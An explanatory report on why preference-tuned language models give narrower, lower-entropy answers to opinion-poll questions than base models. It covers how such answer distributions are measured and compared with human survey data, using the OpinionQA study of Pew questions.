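# Reduced entropy of survey answers in preference-tuned language models

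## What the finding says and the terms it needs

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by assigning a probability to everything that could come next. When researchers give it a multiple-choice question from an opinion poll, it assigns a probability to each answer, and they can compare those probabilities with the poll respondents' answers. Since 2023, several research groups have reported that models tuned on human preferences often put nearly all of the probability on one answer, while the same models before tuning spread it over several.

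A survey question about guns illustrates the pattern. *America's Complex Relationship With Guns* (2017), by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, reports answers to roughly this question: if more Americans owned guns, would there be more crime, less crime or no difference? The public split almost evenly. The human figures below are real, but the model figures are invented for illustration.

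| Answer | US adults, 2017 | Base model (illustration) | Tuned model (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More crime | 35% | 40% | 97% |
| Less crime | 33% | 32% | 2% |
| No difference | 32% | 28% | 1% |

Social scientists care because some of them now use language models in place of survey respondents, a practice they call silicon sampling. They hope to avoid the large samples, high costs and long delays that *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) lists as drawbacks of human surveys. A simulated sample is of little use if it loses the disagreement among people, and in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) the simulated answers varied less than the human ones on every survey item. Ordinary users also ask chatbots contested questions, and *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief, warned that the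 replies could shift users' political beliefs without their noticing.

### From next-token probabilities to an opinion distribution

A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. To ask the model a survey question, researchers write the question with lettered options, end the prompt where the answer letter would come, and read the probability of each letter.

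Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.30, "B" 0.24 and "C" 0.21. The remaining 0.25 goes to tokens that aren't answer options, such as a line break. The researchers discard that remainder and divide each of the three probabilities by their sum, 0.75, which gives 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28, the base model's column in the table. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues applied this procedure to Pew's questions in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), the paper behind the Stanford brief. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) describes it as the de facto standard.

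A model's opinion distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to the answers to a survey question. For a human population, it is the share of respondents who chose each answer, usually weighted to correct for groups that the pollster reached too rarely or too often. The term does not imply that a model holds opinions. Santurkar and colleagues say they do not think models do, and they treat the distribution as a reflection of the people who shaped the model.

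The comparison is still awkward, because a human distribution counts people who each gave one answer, while a model's distribution describes what a single system might write next. One person asked the gun question a hundred times in an afternoon would probably not split their answers 40, 32 and 28. Expecting that split from a model means treating it as a summary of a population, which is more natural for a model of internet text than for a product that developers have trained to reply as one assistant.

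### Why a base model might reproduce disagreement

A base model is a model trained only to predict the next token of text, before any instruction or preference training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives the training rule: at each position the model pays a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it had assigned to the token that really came next, and training adjusts the model to make the average penalty small. (The technical name is cross-entropy loss.)

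Under this rule, a model's average penalty is lowest when its probabilities match how often each answer appears in the training text. For example, the text might contain the same debate about guns a thousand times, with the writers concluding "more crime" 350 times, "less crime" 330 times and "no difference" 320 times. A model that assigns exactly those shares has an average penalty of about 1.10. A model with the probabilities in the tuned column of the table, 97, 2 and 1 per cent, has an average penalty of about 2.78, because it assigns very little probability to two answers that appear often.

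Passages seldom repeat word for word, so the argument needs a more general form, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They consider all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, and compare the total probability it gives them with how often those texts occur in the training distribution. If the two differ, multiplying those probabilities by a common factor and rescaling everything to sum to one could lower the penalty. A model trained to a local minimum should therefore have little mismatch left. The argument covers only one threshold, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker than full calibration, where answers given 60 per cent probability are right 60 per cent of the time.

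They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on questions with options A to D. The base version was well calibrated, and its calibration got worse after reinforcement learning. Those questions had right answers and opinion questions do not, so the plots support the mechanism but do not establish the survey finding. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theory consistent with these measurements, in which calibration should emerge from training with cross-entropy loss. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after preference tuning, but does not rule it out.

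A base model's answers still can't be treated as a survey of public opinion. The model imitates text, and the people who write on the internet are not a random sample of adults. Text in which a single letter follows a bare survey question is also uncommon. The probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" may therefore depend partly on how those letters are generally used in text, and only slightly on what people think about guns.

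### What tuning asks of the model instead

Lambert shows the practical difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, answered George W. Bush, then went off topic to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

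Developers get from one behaviour to the other in stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3. The team hired 40 contractors to write example replies and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Training on example responses to instructions is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The penalty is still the cross-entropy loss, so SFT rewards a model for matching the variety of its training text, just as base-model training does. But the text is now a small set of replies written by people following the same brief.

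Preference tuning, which usually follows, trains the model on human or automated judgements of which response is better. Ouyang and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors ranked several replies to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a single score that predicts its ranking. They then adjusted the language model to write replies that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but needs no separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that one can train the language model directly on pairs of replies, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

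In preference tuning, a reward model scores one reply at a time, and the score does not depend on how often the language model gives that reply. If raters like one answer slightly better than another, the model earns the most reward by giving that answer every time. Both methods limit this by penalising the model for drifting too far from its starting point, and Rafailov and colleagues list preserving diversity among the purposes of that penalty. How much the answers still vary depends on the balance between reward and penalty.

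Some narrowing is deliberate. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its replies. That reasoning is hard to fault for matters of fact, but it applies poorly to the gun question, where the public divides into thirds and a preference for one answer is the raters' preference. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge the raters' influence when they describe InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

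In this report, a tuned model is one that has been through SFT, preference tuning or both. Narrow answers from a tuned model do not prove that tuning narrowed them. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), conventional supervised prediction models also gave answers with less variance than real respondents, which suggests that part of the narrowing comes from the task, because a forecast of one person's answer from limited information tends towards the average. In the same paper, removing the safety training from two tuned models raised the measure of retained variance from 0.85 to 0.90 for gpt-oss but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.45 for Gemma 3. The most informative comparison is therefore a matched pair, a base model and the tuned model made from it, on the same questions.

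### Spread, location and fit

Much confusion in this literature comes from not distinguishing three properties of an opinion distribution. Spread is how widely the probability is distributed across the answers. Its usual measure is entropy, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. Location is the modal answer, the one with the highest probability. Fit is how closely the distribution matches that of a named human population.

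Another of Pew's questions shows how they can differ. In the same 2017 report, 47 per cent of adults said there would be fewer mass shootings if guns were harder to obtain legally, 39 per cent said it would make no difference, and 13 per cent said there would be more. The three models below are again invented. The last column gives half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares and the public's, which is roughly the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the public's.

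| | Fewer | No difference | More | Spread | Modal answer | Distance from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2017 | 47% | 39% | 13% | wide | fewer | |
| Model X | 98% | 1% | 1% | almost none | fewer | about 50 points |
| Model Y | 13% | 39% | 48% | as wide as the public's | more | about 35 points |
| Model Z | 43% | 44% | 13% | as wide as the public's | no difference | about 5 points |

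Model X's top answer is the public's favourite, but its answers have hardly any spread. Model Y's answers have the right spread but reverse the public's preferences. Its entropy still matches because entropy ignores which answer has which share. Model Z's top answer is one point ahead of the public's favourite, but its distribution is by far the closest to the public's. Comparing only the top answers would rank X above Z.

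Santurkar and colleagues found a real case of this in text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that came close to the most common views of liberals and moderates but lost the variety of views within those groups. The location of a model's answers can also change while their spread stays the same. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers told a model to split its answers between two options in stated proportions, then swapped the proportions. The model switched from giving one option nearly every time to giving the other nearly every time, and never produced the requested split.

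A model's answers can have higher entropy and still match the public's less closely. Pew Research Center (2023) reported that 88 per cent of Americans favour preventing mentally ill people from buying guns. A model that divides its probability evenly between favouring and opposing that policy is 38 points off the public's figure, while one that puts 99 per cent on favouring it is 11 points off. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) reported both that base models had higher average entropy than tuned ones and that they were closer to human distributions, but the second result does not follow from the first.

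Entropy across answers also differs from breadth within an answer. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 on disputed yes-or-no questions, sampling five written replies to each question. The base model mostly argued one side per reply, while the chat model more often covered both. The chat model's replies were also more alike, so entropy over the stances fell even though each reply gave a fuller account. A multiple-choice question can't measure that gain in breadth because it allows only one letter as an answer.

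Fit depends on which people the model is compared with. In a Pew Research Center survey, 54 per cent of gun owners said that more guns would mean less crime, compared with 23 per cent of non-owners, and no single distribution of answers can match both groups. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) aims to match a population's answers rather than the single correct answer that machine learning usually assumes, but allows that other goals may suit other settings. Santurkar and colleagues were more cautious. They offered their measure as a probe and warned against optimising it blindly, because a model that represented human opinion perfectly might also replicate human biases.

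## How the entropy of a model's survey answer is measured

Santurkar and colleagues used Pew survey questions, including one about how much people understand about what companies do with their personal data. The options are "a great deal", "some", "very little" and "nothing". Researchers label them A to D, add E for refusing to answer, and read the model's probability for each letter.

The software that runs a model usually reports log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the tokens' probabilities. Raising e to the power of a log-probability recovers the probability. The figures below are invented.

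| Option | Log-probability | Probability | Share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. A great deal | −1.43 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| B. Some | −1.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| C. Very little | −1.83 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| D. Nothing | −2.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| E. Refused | −3.00 | 0.05 | dropped |
| All other tokens | | 0.15 | dropped |

The probabilities of A to D add up to 0.80, and dividing each by 0.80 gives the last column. The entropy of that column is H = −Σ p ln p, the negative of the sum of each share times its natural logarithm. Here it is about 1.34 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. (Some papers use base-2 logarithms and report bits; one nat is 1.44 bits.) A tuned model with shares of 0.99, 0.005, 0.003 and 0.002 has an entropy of about 0.07 nats. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely answers that would be as spread out, which is 3.8 for the first model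 and 1.07 for the second.

The maximum entropy for a question with k options is ln k, which is 0.69 for two options and 1.39 for four. Dividing the entropy by ln k gives the normalised entropy, which is 0.96 for the first model and 0.05 for the second. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* reports normalised entropy so that questions with different numbers of options can be compared.

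The last step is to average the normalised entropy over all the survey questions. An average of 0.5 might come from a model that spreads its probability moderately on every question, or from one that puts all its probability on a single answer for half the questions and splits it evenly among the answers for the rest. The distribution of entropies across questions is therefore worth plotting too.

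### What dropping and rescaling can hide

The list of log-probabilities is often incomplete. When Santurkar and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI's programming interface returned only the 100 most probable tokens, and AI21 Labs' returned only 10. *Questioning the Survey Responses* had only the top five for OpenAI's models. If an answer letter is missing from the list, its probability can't exceed either the smallest probability on the list or the total probability of all unlisted tokens. Santurkar and colleagues gave a missing letter the smaller of these two upper bounds.

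This substitution can only raise the measured entropy, because it overstates the probabilities of the least likely answers without raising them above the others. The error can be much larger for a base model than for a tuned one. Suppose a base model's five listed tokens are A at 0.30, B at 0.20, C at 0.08, and two tokens that aren't answers at 0.12 and 0.06. D is missing, so it gets 0.06. If its true probability is 0.01, the measured entropy is 1.20 nats instead of 1.05. For a tuned model with 0.985 on A, 0.012 on B and 0.0003 on the last listed token, the same rule adds only about 0.005 nats. A short list can therefore exaggerate the difference between the two models. Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own computers can read every token's probability and avoid the problem.

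Rescaling has a different weakness, which is that it hides how much probability the answer letters originally held. If A to D in the example had held 0.08 in total instead of 0.80, in the same proportions, the entropy would still be 1.34 nats. Santurkar and colleagues checked for this and found that the answer letters held at least 30 per cent of the probability on average, and notably more in the tuned models. They considered this enough to show that the distributions were more than noise. But at 30 per cent, the model would usually write something other than an answer letter, and the entropy would describe only the minority of cases in which it wrote one.

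The calculation also excludes refusals. Santurkar and colleagues left out the refusal option because it has no place on a scale from "a great deal" to "nothing", and they reported its share of the letters' probability separately. That share was 13 to 21 per cent in the four base models and about 2 to 4 per cent in OpenAI's three text-davinci models, while 1.5 per cent of human respondents refused. The base models' figures do not necessarily indicate reluctance to answer, because a model choosing at random among five letters would choose the refusal option 20 per cent of the time.

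### When the letter and the written answer differ

A tuned model may begin its reply with "Sure" or an explanation that it has no personal opinions, instead of an answer letter. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters by comparing the most probable answer letter at the first position with the option the model chose in its full written reply. They tested six tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, the dataset that Santurkar and colleagues built from Pew's surveys.

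Searching the written replies for the wording of an option classified only 55 per cent of them correctly, so Wang and colleagues labelled 2,070 replies by hand and trained a classifier on them, which reached 99 per cent. Measuring entropy from free text requires a classifier about that accurate, because random classification errors spread a model's answers over options it did not choose.

The letter and the written answer did not match in 66.2 per cent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model (7 billion parameters) and in 13.3 per cent for the largest (70 billion). Refusals accounted for part of the mismatch. The smallest model refused in 51.4 per cent of its written replies, whereas Santurkar and colleagues had read refusal rates of 1 to 2 per cent from the letters of some tuned models. The two studies tested different models, so the figures do not contradict each other. But the letter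 method assigns a model an opinion distribution on every question, even if the model would decline to answer half of them.

In five of the six models Wang and colleagues tested, the written answers varied less than the letters, which suggests that the narrowness of tuned models is not an artefact of reading one token. The exception was Mixtral 8x7B. They asked each question ten times with the options shuffled and computed the entropy of the ten chosen answers. With the mildest instruction, the smallest Llama 2 model's entropy was 1.19 when they read the letter and 0.41 when they read the text. Another paper, *Look at the Text* (2024), also found that written answers changed less than letters when the prompt changed.

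Wang and colleagues calculated these entropies from the single most likely reply in each run, not from the spread of the model's probabilities. A score of zero therefore means that the same reply was most likely under all ten orders, even if only by a small margin. A model that refuses all ten times also counts as consistent, which may overstate the smallest Llama 2 model's consistency.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice between letter and text. One instruction that Wang and colleagues took from Santurkar and colleagues illustrates the format with a dummy question and "Answer: C". With that example, the largest Llama 2 model's top letter was C about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32.1 per cent when the instruction only asked for a reply that starts with a letter. Since the options were in a new order each time, repeatedly choosing C meant choosing different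 answers, and the entropy over the ten runs rose from 0.54 to 1.25. Santurkar and colleagues had tried the example format as a check and found that it left their ranking of models by similarity to the public largely unchanged, but this doesn't show that the entropies were stable.

Prompt format complicates comparisons between matched base and tuned models. Developers train a tuned model on conversations with special markers around each turn, while the base model has seen mostly plain text. *Questioning the Survey Responses* used one plain format for both, which keeps the prompt the same but tests the tuned model outside its usual setting. Giving each model its natural format tests the tuned model as people use it, but then the models differ in both training and prompt. Reporting the tuned model's entropy under both formats shows how much of the entropy gap the prompt could explain.

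### Counting repeated answers

Some developers do not release log-probabilities, and a reasoning model reasons at length before answering, so the probabilities of its first token do not measure how it will answer. In either case, researchers can instead ask the same question N times, count how often the model gives each answer, and calculate the entropy from the observed shares.

Entropy calculated from the shares of sampled answers is too low on average, as Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022) prove in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*. The shares are right on average, but entropy is a concave function of them, so random errors in the shares lower the estimate more than they raise it. For a question with k possible answers and N draws, the shortfall is roughly (k − 1)/(2N) nats. With four options, that is 0.03 nats for 50 draws and 0.30 nats for five. The simplest remedy,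 the Miller–Madow correction, adds that amount back.

Small samples are still common. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) built one of its sets of distributions from five answers per question, sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature rescales the token probabilities before the model draws a token, and values below 1 favour the most likely tokens, which lowers the entropy a little further. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* used 50 calls for each combination of survey question and described person, so the bias from sample size is small.

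The two models at the start of this section illustrate how the bias affects a comparison. Five draws from the first model, whose true entropy is 1.34 nats, give an estimate of 0.97 on average. (The formula predicts 1.04 because it is an approximation that works better for larger samples.) Five draws from the second, whose true entropy is 0.07, give 0.02 on average. In this example, a small sample therefore understates the difference in entropy, giving 0.95 nats instead of 1.27.

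The correction doesn't fully solve this, because researchers often count only the answers they have seen. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), a study of reasoning problems rather than surveys, drew five answers at each step and calculated a correction of 0.1 nats when two different answers appeared and at most 0.4. When all five answers agree, both the correction and the corrected estimate are zero. A model with a probability of 0.90 on one option and 0.10 on another has an entropy of 0.33 nats, yet it will give five identical answers in 59 per cent of such samples. Only drawing more answers fully solves the problem, and rare answers require very many draws. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), which asked models to choose travel destinations, put the requirement at thousands of calls per distribution.

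### Asking for the percentages

A researcher can also ask the model for a verbalised distribution, in which it writes out the percentage of a population that would choose each option. This gives the model's estimate of other people's answers, whereas letter probabilities and repeated answers measure the model's own choices. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) found cases in which the estimate matched human answers but the choices did not, and called this difference the knowledge-to-simulation gap. In the travel study, single choices were almost always the same, so their entropy was near zero, while the verbalised distributions covered 34 or 35 destinations.

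*BehaviorBench* (2026) found that verbalised distributions tended to be closer to human results than distributions built from simulated answers, though models specially trained on behavioural data tended to do better with simulated answers. The two methods can also give different most common answers for the same group and question, and *Speak vs. Know* (2026) measures this difference.

Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of methods in *Survey Response Generation*. They generated 32 million answers with eight methods and ten open-weight models, asking each model to predict the answers of individual people described in the prompt. They compared the results with an American election study, two German ones and a set of Pew survey questions. Three of the methods used token probabilities. Others made the model choose from a fixed list of valid answers, write out a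 probability for each answer, or reply freely and then classify its own reply.

On the two German surveys, every method outside the token-probability group matched the answers of population groups significantly better than first-token probabilities did. Verbalised distributions reduced the mismatch by 0.22 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also did best on the Pew questions. On the American election study, however, none of the seven alternatives was significantly better than first-token probabilities, and three were significantly worse. Ahnert and colleagues still advise against token-probability methods, partly because those methods often gave different answers when the options were reversed or their letters were removed. For the largest models, agreement across such variations was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 with a fixed list of valid answers, where 0 is chance and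 1 is perfect agreement.

That advice is sound for predicting a survey with a tuned model. It is less useful for comparing the entropy of a base model with that of its tuned version, because all ten models were tuned or reasoning models. Base models are not trained to follow formatting instructions, so asking them for percentages may work badly. The letter method remains the most practical way to give both models in a pair the same test.

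### The entropy of an averaged distribution

Many studies average a model's answers over several versions of a prompt, such as versions that reorder the options or describe a different person. Averaging usually raises the entropy, and a short derivation gives the size of the increase.

Let z stand for the version of the prompt, w(z) for its weight in the average, and p(y|z) for the probability of answer y under that version. The averaged distribution is

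p̄(y) = Σ_z w(z) p(y|z).

Its entropy is −Σ_y p̄(y) ln p̄(y). Substituting the definition for the first p̄(y) gives

H(p̄) = −Σ_z w(z) Σ_y p(y|z) ln p̄(y).

The logarithm can be split into two parts, ln p̄(y) = ln p(y|z) − ln [p(y|z)/p̄(y)], and the entropy then splits as well:

H(p̄) = Σ_z w(z) H(p(·|z)) + Σ_z w(z) Σ_y p(y|z) ln [p(y|z)/p̄(y)].

The entropy of the answers pooled across versions is the average entropy within each version plus the mutual information between the answer and the version. The mutual information measures how much knowing the version reduces uncertainty about the answer. It is never negative, and it is zero only when every version produces the same distribution of answers.

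Two invented models show why the split matters. Each answers a yes-or-no question in two wordings.

| | "Yes" under wording 1 | "Yes" under wording 2 | Average entropy | Mutual information | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Model Q | 98% | 2% | 0.098 | 0.595 | 0.693 |

After averaging over wordings, both models split their probability evenly across the answers. P does so for each wording, while Q puts nearly all its probability on one answer, which changes with the wording. The entropy of the averaged distribution does not capture this difference, so a study that reports only that figure cannot show which pattern a model follows.

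Whether high mutual information is desirable depends on what the researcher averages over. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022) averages over different inputs and looks for prompts with high mutual information, because a useful model should give confident answers that depend on the input. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) averages over clarified versions of an ambiguous question and uses the mutual information to estimate how much uncertainty comes from the ambiguity. Some mutual information is desirable when the average is over descriptions of different people, since different people should answer differently. It is undesirable when the average is over option orders, because the order carries no information about anyone's opinion.

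The identity also shows why token probabilities can understate the entropy of a reasoning model's answers. Ahnert and colleagues read these probabilities just after the reasoning ends. By then the reasoning may already have settled on an answer, so the entropy can be close to zero even if another attempt would have reached a different one. Reading the probabilities after a single passage of reasoning therefore estimates only the first term. Sampling answers repeatedly, with new reasoning each time, captures both terms.

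### Distances from the public's answers

As the mass-shootings example showed, entropy can't measure fit. It also doesn't depend on the order of the options. A model split evenly between "a great deal" and "nothing" has the same entropy as one split evenly between "a great deal" and "some", although the first describes a polarised public and the second a fairly united one. Measuring fit requires a distance between two distributions, and studies in this field use several such distances.

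Total variation distance, the measure in the mass-shootings table, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' shares for each answer. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of p ln (p/q) over the answers, where p is one distribution and q the other. Swapping p and q changes the result, and the divergence is infinite if p gives any probability to an answer that has none in q. When q is an even split over k answers, the divergence is ln k − H, where H is the entropy of p. This is the amount by which the entropy falls short of its maximum. Raising a model's entropy therefore always brings it closer to an even split by this measure, but it improves the model's fit to the public only to the extent that the public is evenly split too.

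Jensen–Shannon distance avoids both drawbacks. It is the square root of the difference between the entropy of the averaged distributions and the average of their entropies. That difference is the mutual information from the identity above, with the model and the public as the two versions. The maximum distance is 1 with base-2 logarithms but about 0.83 with natural ones, so figures from different papers may need converting before they can be compared.

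None of these measures uses the order of the options. Santurkar and colleagues give an example in which every human answers "a great deal", one model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". Both models have a total variation distance of 1 from the human answers, though the first is closer. They therefore use the 1-Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move and how many steps along the scale it moves. On a four-point scale, the first model is one step away and the second is three. They divide the distance by the number of steps between the ends of the scale, subtract the result from 1 and average over questions, so a score of 1 is a perfect match. The method assumes that all steps are equally large, and it needs a special rule for options such as "neither", which Santurkar and colleagues place at the mean of the other positions.

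The table below shows three of the distances for the question about companies and personal data. The public's shares are invented. The first two models are those from the start of the section, and the third assigns a probability of 0.99 to "some" instead of "a great deal".

| | Shares for A, B, C, D | Entropy (nats) | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon (natural logs) | Wasserstein ÷ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
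| Public | 0.10, 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 | 1.25 | | | |
| Base model | 0.30, 0.35, 0.20, 0.15 | 1.34 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Tuned, prefers A | 0.99, 0.005, 0.003, 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Tuned, prefers B | 0.005, 0.99, 0.003, 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The two tuned models have identical entropy, but the one that prefers the public's favourite answer is much closer to the public on every distance. The relative gap between the models is largest in the Wasserstein column, because "some" is near the middle of the scale and most of the public is only a step away. The Wasserstein distance loses this advantage on vote choice, because the parties have no agreed order. Ahnert and colleagues therefore used total variation for the three election surveys and kept the Wasserstein distance for the Pew questions.

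## The 2023 OpinionQA result

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 polls that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021 on its American Trends Panel, a standing group of about 10,000 people. Pew recruits the panel by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. Each poll had between 2,500 and 10,200 respondents. The 1,498 questions range from gun ownership and race to whether people trust their partner with money.

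The researchers edited the questions as little as they could. They reworded questions that referred to an earlier one, so that each could stand alone, and left out questions whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer. Pew records respondents' demographics, so the researchers could calculate a separate opinion distribution for each of 60 groups, such as Democrats, Hindus, people over 65 and people with a family income below $30,000.

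"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" tested nine models on Pew survey questions, with the options in Pew's order and no description of a respondent in the prompt. It measured the probability each model assigned to each answer letter.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | OpenAI | 350 million | base |
| davinci | OpenAI | 175 billion | base |
| j1-grande | AI21 Labs | 17 billion | base, as far as is known |
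| j1-jumbo | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | base, as far as is known |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | AI21 Labs | 17 billion | tuned to follow instructions, method unclear |
| text-ada-001 | OpenAI | not listed | tuned, method not listed |
| text-davinci-001 | OpenAI | 175 billion | SFT |
| text-davinci-002 | OpenAI | 175 billion | SFT |
| text-davinci-003 | OpenAI | 175 billion | RLHF |

The classification relies on what the companies had made public, and Santurkar and colleagues warn that some of the supposed base models, such as j1-grande, may also have had instruction training. SFT and preference tuning also overlap. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate both human-written replies and highly scored model-written replies. Judgements of quality therefore influenced this model too, but only through the choice of training examples.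 For text-davinci-003, OpenAI used reinforcement learning against a reward model, the method described earlier for InstructGPT.

### One model with almost no spread

On most questions, text-davinci-003 had a very narrow opinion distribution, typically with a probability above 0.99 on one option. For a question with four options, the entropy would then be below 0.07 nats, or about 5 per cent of the maximum. In an appendix, Santurkar and colleagues plot the entropy of the models' answers alongside that of human answers. They conclude that text-davinci-003 tends to put most of its probability on a single option, whereas human answers vary a fair amount. They give no entropy figures for the other tuned models and do not describe any of them as similarly concentrated. The result is often a useful example of what tuning can do, but it is a finding about only one model.

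Even text-davinci-003 sometimes splits its probability between answers. The paper's opening example is a question about how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence, which the model answers as a Democrat. The paper shows log-probabilities of −0.6 for "a great deal" and −0.8 for "a fair amount", which rescale to shares of 0.55 and 0.45. The entropy is 0.69 nats, half the maximum for four options. The other two options have a probability of about two in a million or less, so the model splits its answers only between neighbouring points at one end of the scale.

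### Similarity to the public

The main results are about how closely the models' answers matched those of the US public, not how varied the answers were. Santurkar and colleagues scored each model with a measure based on the Wasserstein distance, on which 1 is a perfect match. All 60 demographic groups matched the US public as a whole more closely than any of the nine models did. Most of the models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

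The table gives the scores for political moderates only. The right-hand column comes from a check in which the researchers shuffled the answer options.

| Model | Pew's order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 0.822 | 0.811 |
| j1-jumbo | 0.814 | 0.801 |
| j1-grande | 0.810 | 0.806 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) | 0.804 | 0.796 |
| davinci | 0.792 | 0.800 |
| text-davinci-002 (SFT) | 0.763 | 0.713 |
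| text-davinci-001 (SFT) | 0.716 | 0.670 |
| text-ada-001 (tuned) | 0.706 | 0.655 |
| text-davinci-003 (RLHF) | 0.705 | 0.687 |

OpenAI's tuned models also resembled different groups of people than its base models did. Among the five ideological groups, davinci's answers were closest to those of moderates, at 0.792, with liberals at 0.774 and conservatives at 0.773. Text-davinci-003's answers were closest to those of liberals, at 0.721, compared with 0.683 for conservatives. Its answers had therefore shifted towards liberal views, but they still matched liberals less closely than davinci's did.

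OpenAI's tuned models best matched liberal, well-educated and well-paid groups. These groups resemble the InstructGPT contractors, whom Ouyang and colleagues described as mostly young people with college degrees. Santurkar and colleagues note the resemblance but do not claim that the raters caused the shift, because OpenAI has not published who rated replies for its commercial models.

A model can score well just by spreading its probability over the options, so a high score does not show that it has learned what the public thinks. The best score in the table belongs to ada, the smallest model in the study. The invented public from the previous section splits 10, 40, 35 and 15 per cent over four options. An even split scores 0.92 against this public without using any information about it, while putting all the probability on the public's most common answer scores only 0.75.

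Santurkar and colleagues offer OpinionQA as a probe, not as a target to optimise. They mention that models could copy human biases, and that models which adapt to each user's group could create echo chambers. The even split adds a practical reason for caution, since a developer could raise the score of a model like text-davinci-003 by flattening its answers without teaching it anything about the public.

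### Testing for the most common view

A model that nearly always gives one answer might be giving an answer that few people share, or the most common answer in some group. Santurkar and colleagues designed a test to find out which was true of text-davinci-003.

They started with a group's real answers to a question and sharpened them by temperature scaling. If pᵢ is the share of the group that chose answer i, the sharpened share is

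pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T),

where T is the temperature. They set T to 0.001, which raises every share to the power of 1,000. If 40 per cent of a group chose one answer and 35 per cent another, the ratio between the two grows from 1.14 to about 10⁵⁸. The sharpened distribution therefore has practically all its weight on the modal answer, however narrow the original lead. The researchers report that other temperatures gave fairly similar results.

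They then compared each model's answers on contentious topics with each ideological group's answers, both real and sharpened. Unlike any other model's, text-davinci-003's answers seemed to converge on the modal views of liberals and moderates.

Sharpening the human answers changes the scores even for a model that has no information about the group. The table below uses the same invented distribution of 10, 40, 35 and 15 per cent, whose modal answer is B.

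| Model's answers | Score against real answers | Score against sharpened answers |
|---|---|---|
| All on A | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| All on B | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| All on C | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| All on D | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Even split | 0.92 | 0.67 |

After sharpening, the model that always answers B gets a perfect score, as intended. But the model that always answers A also scores better, although A is the group's least popular answer. A model that put all its probability on one option chosen at random would average 0.63 against the real answers and 0.67 against the sharpened ones. A better match with a sharpened distribution is therefore weak evidence that a model picks a group's most popular answers. The difference between groups is more informative, because sharpening affects them all similarly. The match was to liberals and moderates in particular, and text-davinci-003's answers were also closest to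 those of liberals in the unsharpened data.

Santurkar and colleagues' most vivid example is approval of Joe Biden, which text-davinci-003 put at more than 99 per cent. They say the model's answers are close to a caricature of the groups it resembles. They argue that comparing only the most common answers would hide this loss of variation and make the model look highly representative of Democrats.

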